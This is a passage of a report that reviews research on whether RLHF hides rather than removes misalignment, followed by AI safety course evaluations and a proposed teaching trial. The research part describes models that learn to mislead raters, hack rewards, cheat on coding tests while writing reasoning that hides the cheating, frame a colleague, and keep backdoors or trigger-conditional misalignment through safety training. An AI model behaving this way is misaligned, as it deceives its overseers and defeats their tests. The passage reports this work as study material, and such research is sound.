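Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* For the reading task, the program cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. In some 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information for the language model to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument but none of the story, so it couldn't check which answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, so the models could raise their reward only by arguing better.

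Chandna and colleagues then corrected the Chatbot Arena setting. They switched to a newer model that could take in the whole story, had it reason step by step, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, the opposite of the original result.

They also kept the new model but brought back the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, but this run suggests that something else they changed also mattered. They lacked the computing power to find out what.

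Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain in the other two settings. Their criticism weakens the programming result the least. The code truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics said in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of their post, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

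In the forum version, Wen's team replies that many training frameworks cut long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs still face this problem. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long document. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

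The reply is reasonable about the raters, since the masking argument assumes raters who can't check an answer. It is weaker about the model, which usually wasn't capable of finding the right answer. The reading experiment doesn't test the case that worries safety researchers, in which a model can find the right answer but learns to give a more convincing wrong one because its raters can't tell the difference.

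The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say products trained on users' reactions, rather than paid raters' judgements, have already done so. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fits that description, though it is evidence more about flattery than about wrong answers that look right.

### Misalignment that survives in some settings

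Researchers can also look for the milder version of masking by giving a model a fault and trying to train it away. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Dung and Mai report that RLHF, fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers, and training against adversarial prompts can together fail to remove it. Because the researchers planted the fault deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

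Anthropic and Redwood Research addressed this question in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). They trained models on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training. Some learned to reward hack, meaning they got high scores in ways the designers hadn't intended. These models then behaved badly on tests unrelated to code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the Anthropic model still showed this misalignment after RLHF, but only in some contexts. A plausible explanation is that safety data for assistants consists largely of conversations, so a model can learn to behave well in chat without changing what it does in other work. One of the remedies that worked was more varied safety training, which fits this explanation.

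Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the pattern with supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code to induce emergent misalignment, then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest replies. The models could then look aligned on the usual test questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the coding data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

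Another experiment mixed the two kinds of data from the start. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. With an instruction to fill in a code template, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

A simpler version trained GPT-4o on recipes. One-fifth were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have judged the model safe.

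The later training often eliminated misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and reduced it on prompts with the trigger, so it removed some misalignment as well as hiding some. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small and artificial.

### An attempt to repeat it on open models

The original Anthropic experiment is hard to check because outsiders have neither Claude's parameters nor the details of its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated much of it with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They made it possible to cheat on the coding tasks, for example by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. In one setting, they told the models about the cheats and asked them not to cheat. In another, they fine-tuned the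 models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats.

Most of the models learned to cheat, but they didn't consistently become misaligned in other ways. Among the runs trained on invented documents, those that learned to cheat had average misalignment of between 5.7% and 12.8% across the tests. Much of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. The researchers suspect that larger models, or a greater variety of cheats, might produce more misalignment. They didn't test RLHF as a way to fix the misalignment and left out several of the usual later stages of training, so their results are evidence about how often misalignment arises, and only indirectly about whether RLHF hides it.

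One side result is closer to masking. The researchers varied the penalty on drift from the starting model, which RLHF also uses. Models trained without the penalty tended to write openly about cheating in their reasoning, while some trained with it cheated but wrote as if they were honestly trying to solve the problem. The researchers compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the effect. A reader who deleted the reasoning from one of their models found that it still cheated 20 times out of 20, so the written reasoning may have had little to do with the cheating. Either way, the reasoning would have misled anyone who relied on it to tell whether the model was cheating.

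### When safety training protects a model

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, took models that had already had instruction and safety training and rewarded them for pleasing simulated users. Half the users were easy to exploit, such as an aspiring fashion model who asks whether she should take up smoking to stay thin and hopes for a yes. The rest wanted something closer to good advice. The researchers measured how much more harmful the replies to exploitable users were than the replies to everyone else.

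The paper's full title adds that the "direction" of the effect depends on the environment, but the effect that reversed was that of model size, not safety training. Among 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones did less harm when the chatbot played a therapist (a rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84) and more when it was a general assistant giving advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). Telling the general assistant that it was a therapist broke the link between size and harm. Larger models seemed better both at responding to an explicit warning sign, such as a note that the user was vulnerable, and at noticing from someone's tone that they wanted approval.

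The researchers tested the effect of safety training only in the therapist setting, where they ran the same procedure on two 7-billion-parameter base models. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little or no harm. This is probably because this kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies a model already produces. If earlier training has made harmful replies very rare, the model seldom gets rewarded for them.

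This counts against the strongest form of the masking argument, in which safety training changes only surface behavior, because here it also affected what the models learned next. But the protection had limits that were hard to find by testing the models beforehand. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, began with no measurable difference in how they treated the two groups of users. The 4-billion-parameter model resisted becoming harmful for about half the training, then ended up more harmful than some smaller models. Most of the safety benchmarks the researchers tried didn't predict which models would become harmful. The users were language models, so the results may not apply to real people.

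*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a June 2026 paper, includes a similar comparison between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Training for consistency increased flattery by 19.8% in the base version and left it almost unchanged in the tuned one. Reward hacking fell by similar amounts in the two versions, 16.0% and 14.9%. The earlier instruction tuning therefore protected the model against flattery, which raters might notice in conversation, but made little difference to reward hacking, which arises elsewhere. The tuned version had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the protection can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

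### Christiano's replies

Christiano responded to the masking argument in 2023, before any of these experiments. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he accepted that some things look fine but are bad. He denied that RLHF therefore causes problems to go unstudied or unfixed.

He argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. The later work supports him. Eshuijs and colleagues compared chat models with base models and found that safety training was protective. Golechha and colleagues used versions of the Olmo models saved before post-training. In Wen's study, the evaluators were the weak overseers, and the known answers served as the stronger check. But comparing models before and after post-training requires access to the earlier versions. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models only after post-training,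 so Golechha and colleagues couldn't study them from an earlier stage.

Christiano also argued that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce, particularly models that mislead or overpower their overseers. The evidence for this is mixed. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public model that exploits flaws in RLHF reward models and conceals doing so. Researchers can use it to practise finding hidden objectives, as four teams of people had done with an earlier version. The model suits Christiano's purpose, but its developers trained it to behave that way. Wen and colleagues had hoped to show the failure arising without deliberate training, but the re-examination leaves that in doubt for the reading task. The most natural example so far, Anthropic's, came from rewards for passing coding tests, with no human raters.

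Christiano's last reply is to the worry that RLHF lets developers avoid fixing problems at a deeper level. He thinks it is far too optimistic to assume that superficial problems force people to look for deep fixes. Without RLHF, he expects developers would try many other hacks first, then use RLHF if those failed. No experiment has tested how companies respond to visible faults. But Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good examples into the training data also hid misalignment, without any reinforcement learning, so a company that gave up RLHF for simpler methods would have the same problem.

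### What happens to people's confidence

Guest and colleagues disagree with Christiano about Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. They think Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make Sydney less blatantly misaligned, and that it may have been good for the world that it didn't. Sydney's threats and insults did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. RLHF might have made the chatbot pleasant without showing that the same method would work on a far more capable system. Christiano's reply still applies to Microsoft, which patched the chatbot. But Guest and colleagues are thinking of the public and governments, who might respond to a failure with stricter rules even if the company only patches it.

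They describe several ways to get a false sense of security. Someone deciding whether to release a system may believe it is more aligned than it is, as the evaluators of the robot hand did, or may not expect users to get around its refusals. Techniques that make today's models safe may persuade people that AI in general is safe, even though the techniques might fail on later models. Companies may also do safety work mainly for appearances. People may mistake a partial fix for a complete one. For example, a model that refuses to help make weapons from viruses might still help make them from other pathogens.

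These are arguments about how people might react, and Guest and colleagues don't measure how often people react that way. Wen's study comes closest to measuring it. After RLHF, the readers approved more of the wrong answers with complete confidence, though the payments discouraged them from saying they were unsure. Still, someone judging one answer in three minutes is in a very different position from a regulator or an executive with months to look at test results.

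The study does suggest why more testing may not help. Developers usually catch a bad model by reading some of its outputs, but a model that has learned to convince raters may also convince developers. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. Training a model on human approval and then testing it on human approval uses two safeguards that miss mostly the same problems.

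Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors, honest statements about whether a technique is likely to work on more capable systems, and keeping the ability to change or withdraw a system after release. They also warn that a partial fix can be dangerous even when everyone knows it is partial. A very unreliable system is too risky for its developer to release, and a very reliable one is mostly safe for everybody. A partial fix can move a system into the range between, where it may be safe enough for the company to release but still too dangerous for society.

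### Wording the claim for a class

A lecturer can accurately say that safety training, including RLHF, sometimes leaves misalignment in place in situations that the training and the tests didn't cover. The claim that RLHF teaches models to deceive people is much less well supported. A course that assigns Wen and colleagues for that claim, as MIT's reading group does, should assign the re-examination in the same week and point out that the programming result has held up better than the reading result.

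A lecturer also needs to say what kind of training each experiment used, since much of the evidence doesn't come from RLHF alone. The road trip and the fishing trip make a good opening example, because students can see the model pass one test and fail the other before they hear any theory. The lecturer can then ask what other tests the developers would have needed to find the fault if they hadn't known which recipes were in the training data.

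## What students take from each framing

The evidence on what students learn about RLHF consists mostly of teachers' observations and posts by students who chose to write about a course. Only BlueDot seems to have asked its students to explain RLHF and published a summary of their answers.

### What newcomers miss

In 2024, BlueDot Impact published a list of articles it wanted someone to write for its courses, starting with an explanation of RLHF's problems. BlueDot wrote that people new to the field don't immediately see why RLHF leaves many safety problems unsolved. Its alignment course taught students about sycophants, models that seek approval, and schemers, models that hide goals of their own. Students also read the survey by Casper and colleagues, did exercises on it, and returned to RLHF's problems briefly in the unit on scalable oversight. Even so, BlueDot found that "people still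 often come out with a slightly confused understanding". It thought the material was too fragmented, and that the survey was too long for beginners and gave too little sense of which problems mattered most.

BlueDot gave no examples of the confusion and no count of confused students. Some may have thought RLHF solved alignment, some that it achieved nothing, and others may have lost track of the steps. A teacher would need a different remedy for each. BlueDot was more specific about policymakers, who sometimes believe that safety fine-tuning is robust. It feared that, in the worst case, they would legally require such training and consider that enough. A course that presents RLHF only as successful alignment work could easily encourage that mistake.

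BlueDot Impact asked for a short article with many examples that would explain flattery, deception, jailbreaks and the removal of safety training from open models. It listed two optional topics, mode collapse and the "dual-use nature" of RLHF, meaning that whoever controls the training can steer a model towards any outputs they like. The published article covers the four required topics and three others, but neither of the optional ones. Students now read it instead of the survey and get a clearer account of how RLHF fails. They still aren't told that the method can work exactly as intended for someone with bad intentions.

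BlueDot also changed parts of the course outside the RLHF unit. BlueDot Impact explained that the extra session in the June 2024 round covered robustness, unlearning (making a model lose dangerous knowledge) and control. Jones reports that the same round introduced self-marked comprehension exercises for every session. BlueDot hasn't published the scores.

How a teacher asks about failures may also matter. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, a review of the previous round, Jones (2024) had the impression that group discussions were more productive when the prompt asked how to improve a proposal than when it asked why a technique might be insufficient. He was describing discussions in general and did not test this on the RLHF unit. BlueDot's guiding question for the new article was why RLHF doesn't solve alignment, which is the kind he found less productive.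 A teacher could use the article and then ask students to fix one of the faults it describes.

### Eight weeks later

BlueDot Impact interviewed students from the June round about eight weeks after they had studied RLHF and asked them to explain it. Most gave an accurate but vague answer. They said that developers start with a model trained on internet text, people give feedback on its replies, and training makes the model produce more of what people rate highly. They also knew that this can lead to flattery, deception and invented facts, because people often pick replies that please them or merely look right.

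Few students could explain how the feedback gets into the model. Some mentioned the reward model, the reinforcement learning step or Elo, the rating system used in chess. BlueDot's ideal answer included all three, along with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That was a demanding standard, and including Elo was odd. InstructGPT's reward model learned directly from people's choices, so a student who left out Elo had made no mistake. Leaving out the reward model is more serious, because a student who thinks human ratings act directly on the chatbot can explain flattery, but not why a chatbot's score can keep rising while people like its answers less.

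The interviews are the best available evidence of what students learn about RLHF, but they are weak evidence. BlueDot doesn't report how many people it interviewed. It invited students who had dropped out, but none replied, and according to Jones only 67% of the June students attended the last session of the learning phase. The interviewer also worked for the organisation that had taught the course. Because the interviews covered only people who had stayed, they can't show whether teaching improved, even if the result looks better than the "slightly confused understanding" of earlier students.

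Interviewees named the session on RLHF and Constitutional AI as one of the two hardest. BlueDot also found that people got confused about inner and outer alignment, a distinction students had been asked to apply in a classroom table of RLHF failures. Few had done the optional readings. Jones found that hardly any optional reading had more than 20 readers in the March round, so most students probably skipped Christiano's post on the impact of RLHF.

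### Lost causes and excitement

A framing might affect more than students' understanding of the method. In *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, Eleni Angelou, who was about to teach her AI safety course for the fourth time, described five ways such courses can go wrong. Two of them match framings of RLHF, although she doesn't discuss RLHF.

One risk is that students come to see alignment as a lost cause, because the problem looks too hard and the time too short. A unit that spends most of its hours on RLHF's failures could have that effect. Angelou responds by emphasising the work people are doing on alignment and governance, and by showing students how they could join it. She was also adding a discussion of proposals to pause AI development.

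Students can also become more excited about capabilities than about safety. Angelou thinks this is more common among people with technical backgrounds who like building tools. A unit in which students train a chatbot until users prefer it seems likely to appeal to the same people. She recommends explaining the conceptual problem clearly, with many examples and in terms familiar to industry. For RLHF, a course might describe mistakes that raters can't detect as product defects that reach customers, a problem engineers would recognise at once.

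Angelou's list is a set of warnings. She says these problems have mostly not happened in her own teaching, and that she thought about them to prevent them. Many of her students major in psychology or economics, so she may also have had fewer of the keen builders she worries about. Her other three warnings are about courses that give no historical context, students who think algorithmic bias matters more, and courses that end without practical next steps.

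Harvard's official evaluation of Barak's course, which taught RLHF as a stage of training, offers a partial check on both fears. Harvard (2025) received responses from 44 of 65 students, but only about 30 answered most questions. None of the questions was about RLHF. The most relevant comment came from a student who wanted the technical content of week 2, which covered training, "expanded upon".

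About a dozen students described how the course had changed their views on AI safety, and none of them sounded hopeless. One took comfort from the number of people thinking about the problem. Another felt safety research was more achievable than expected. These answers suggest that a semester on AI safety needn't discourage students, but they don't show how a course centred on RLHF's failures would have gone.

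One student answered that the course had convinced them that alignment is closely tied to capabilities, so people focused on understanding capabilities should keep in touch with safety research, because its methods can make models "better (as well as safer)". Habryka might see that as the harm he warned about, since someone interested in capabilities had found a new source of techniques. AE Studio would probably welcome it, since the student now had a reason to follow safety research. This is a single comment, from someone who seems to have been interested in capabilities before the course.

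The evaluation also included a question on whether the course had affected students' plans for study or work. Of 32 who answered, 18 chose "quite a bit" or "very much so". The answers didn't show in which direction, so a student who now hoped to join a product team would have counted the same as one who hoped to study deception. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* describes a second questionnaire, which 21 of 69 students answered. Rinberg had ChatGPT summarise the answers and filtered the result very little. The summary mentions more interest in safety research, particularly among early-career students, but doesn't mention RLHF.

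A more critical student told Harvard that the course took industry's work on safety "as gospel" and left too little time for argument. The student also thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. This was a minority view, since 27 of the 29 who answered said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But Rinberg reports that students wanted, fairly strongly, more time to question the guest speakers. Students who don't argue about contested claims are likely to adopt whatever classification of RLHF they find in their reading.

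Barak may have better evidence than either questionnaire. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he writes that students comment on the readings online before class and that he reads the comments to see what confuses them. The post doesn't describe the comments in detail, but an anonymised set from the training week would show which parts of RLHF students misunderstood before the lecture.

### Three people's notes

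Students' published notes are more detailed than survey answers, though only keen students tend to write them. Three sets of notes cover RLHF, each from a different course.

One reader of the list for Stanford's CS120 had assumed that developers used each human rating immediately to adjust the chatbot, until the material explained the reward model. The reader called RLHF the most widely deployed alignment technique, but ended by wondering whether its results look good enough that people stop being critical, a concern close to the masking argument.

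*Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2025), a BlueDot student's blog post on the RLHF week, is more enthusiastic. It treats RLHF as a way to make an already useful model less harmful, says little about models deceiving people, and calls it "amazing that RLHF works as well as it does". The student was "very positive" about Constitutional AI and thought the harder problem was deciding whose principles a model should follow, a question the student credits to the group discussion. The discussion also touched on the commercial question of whether smaller companies could afford RLHF.

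The post mistakenly says that the copy of the starting model, which developers use to measure drift, keeps the trained model "coherent (or useful)". The drift penalty preserves usefulness only if the starting model was useful. The mistake suggests that the "coherence coach" in the GPT-2 video was more memorable than the formula, which fits what BlueDot's interviewees said about remembering diagrams and other visual material.

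At Harvard, Chen wrote that human feedback in RLHF was first a score for each reply, that it then "morphed" into comparisons, and that some developers added reward models to save labour. This order fits older systems such as TAMER, but the 2017 paper used both comparisons and a learned reward from the start. Chen's notes outline a lecture, so the order may not be his own.

Nobody can attribute these differences to framing, because the three writers had different backgrounds, readings and purposes. The notes are more useful for writing test questions, because each contains a misunderstanding or a gap that a teacher could look for in other students.

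### A course that put capabilities first

A Japanese course comes closest to testing the order in which students learn about capabilities and safety. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes the seven-week graduate course, taught at a science and engineering university on the principle "Capabilities first, safety second". Students began with machine learning and generative models, moved on to alignment in the third week, and finished by planning how to evaluate and reduce a particular risk. They wrote no code. The published plan lists Constitutional AI as a topic for group discussion but doesn't mention RLHF.

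Of 35 students, 19 answered a voluntary survey at the end. Five questions, rated from 1 to 5, covered machine learning fundamentals, applications, ethics and safety reasoning, engagement, and overall satisfaction, and two more were open-ended. None of the seven was about RLHF. For ethics and safety reasoning, 11 students chose the top rating and five chose the second highest. Tan and colleagues observe that confidence in safety reasoning rose along with knowledge of capabilities, and suggest that teaching the two together helped.

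On each of the survey's three knowledge questions, exactly 16 of the 19 students chose one of the top two ratings, one was neutral and two chose the lowest. The same students probably gave much the same answer each time, based on how they felt about the course. Tan and colleagues gave no test before or after the course, and they acknowledge that the survey relies on self-reports, may over-represent satisfied students and can't show what caused any gain. Still, most students seem to find starting with capabilities acceptable, and one group's project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper.

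Some of the students asked for coding or short demonstrations. Harvard's students also wanted more technical work, as did 6% of respondents to BlueDot's March 2024 survey. A lecturer who follows such requests will probably add programming to the RLHF unit, since its algorithms are easy to turn into exercises. Whether this pushes students towards capabilities depends on what the code measures. Technical work can teach a limit of RLHF, for example. One BlueDot project, described in a BlueDot Impact article, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat in 30 minutes at no cost, whereas an earlier team had needed just under $200.

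| Evidence | People | Measure | Question about RLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, June 2024 interviews | Number not reported; none had dropped out | Explaining the method about eight weeks later | Yes |
| Jones, March 2024 review | 6,118 ratings of core readings | Average rating of 4.35 out of 5 | No test of understanding |
| *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety* | One teacher, three rounds of a course | Her own observations | No |
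| Harvard, official evaluation | 44 of 65 students | Ratings and comments | No |
| *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* | 21 of 69 students | Open answers, summarised by ChatGPT | None reported |
| Tan and colleagues | 19 of 35 students | Five self-ratings and two open questions | No |

### A trial of the framings

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of the framings. A renewed search found only randomised trials on other subjects, two of which offer useful methods. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) randomly assigned students in an introductory programming course to one of four kinds of instruction on using chatbots. It tested them straight away and again about six weeks later in a supervised paper exam. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) randomised whole courses, so that everyone in a class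 had the same access to AI. Instructors had to choose their measures of learning before they knew their assigned condition.

A trial of the two RLHF framings could randomise whole discussion groups rather than individual students, because students in the same group would soon tell each other what they had read. Every group would study the same pipeline, formulas and pair of scores. The groups would differ only in the unit's title, learning objective, opening reading and exercise. Organisers should also assign facilitators at random, since a good facilitator could easily matter more than the unit's title.

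The test would cover which problems RLHF fixes and which it leaves. Students might read three short cases and say whether RLHF explains the behaviour or could correct it, and why. In the first, a chatbot that used to help with bank robberies now refuses. In the second, a chatbot leaves an important clause out of a summary, and its raters never had time to read the original. In the third, a boat-racing program exploits a bug to score points, with no human raters involved. The third case would show which students had learned to blame RLHF for every failure.

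The answer key must not favour one framing. The test can mark students on whether raters can penalise an error they never noticed, because all sides accept the same answer. The sides disagree about whether RLHF is "really" alignment work, so the trial should record students' opinions on that without marking them. Graders shouldn't know which framing a student was taught. Students should take the test without a chatbot, because most of BlueDot's interviewees used AI to explain technical ideas, and take it again about eight weeks later.

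The number of students depends on how large a difference the trial needs to detect. Suppose 50% of students answer correctly with one framing and 65% with another. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed for each framing is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to those two choices. With $p_1 = 0.50$ and $p_2 = 0.65$,

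$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25+0.2275)}{0.0225} \approx 166.4$$

which means 167 students for each framing.

That formula treats every student as independent, but people who discuss RLHF together will tend to give similar answers. The intra-group correlation, $\rho$, measures how similar. It is 0 if groups make no difference and 1 if everyone in a group scores the same. With groups of $m$ students, the required number grows by a factor of

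$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 7 \times 0.1 = 1.7$$

for groups of eight and a correlation of 0.1. Since $166.4 \times 1.7$ is about 283, each framing needs 36 full groups, or 288 students. The 0.1 is an assumption. If the correlation were 0.2, the trial would need about 400 students for each framing.

Comparing all three framings requires even more students, because making three comparisons raises the risk of a false result. Dividing the 5% risk among the three comparisons raises the requirement to about 378 students per framing, which comes to 144 groups and 1,152 students in all. No university course in this report is close to that size. A trial would need an organisation that runs many online groups, or a collaboration between universities like the one behind the 19-university trial, which included 42 instructors and 7,200 students.

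Dropout would be harder to deal with than sample size. If only two-thirds of each group took the final test, a two-framing trial with a correlation of 0.1 would need 45 groups per framing, or 360 enrolled students. But adding groups can't correct for students leaving one framing more often than the other. If a unit on RLHF's failures persuaded some students that alignment was a lost cause, those students might stop coming, and the rest could still score well. Organisers should therefore report attendance for each framing and try to test the people who left. They should also ask everyone about career plans before the unit and a year after it, with separate answers for safety research and product work.
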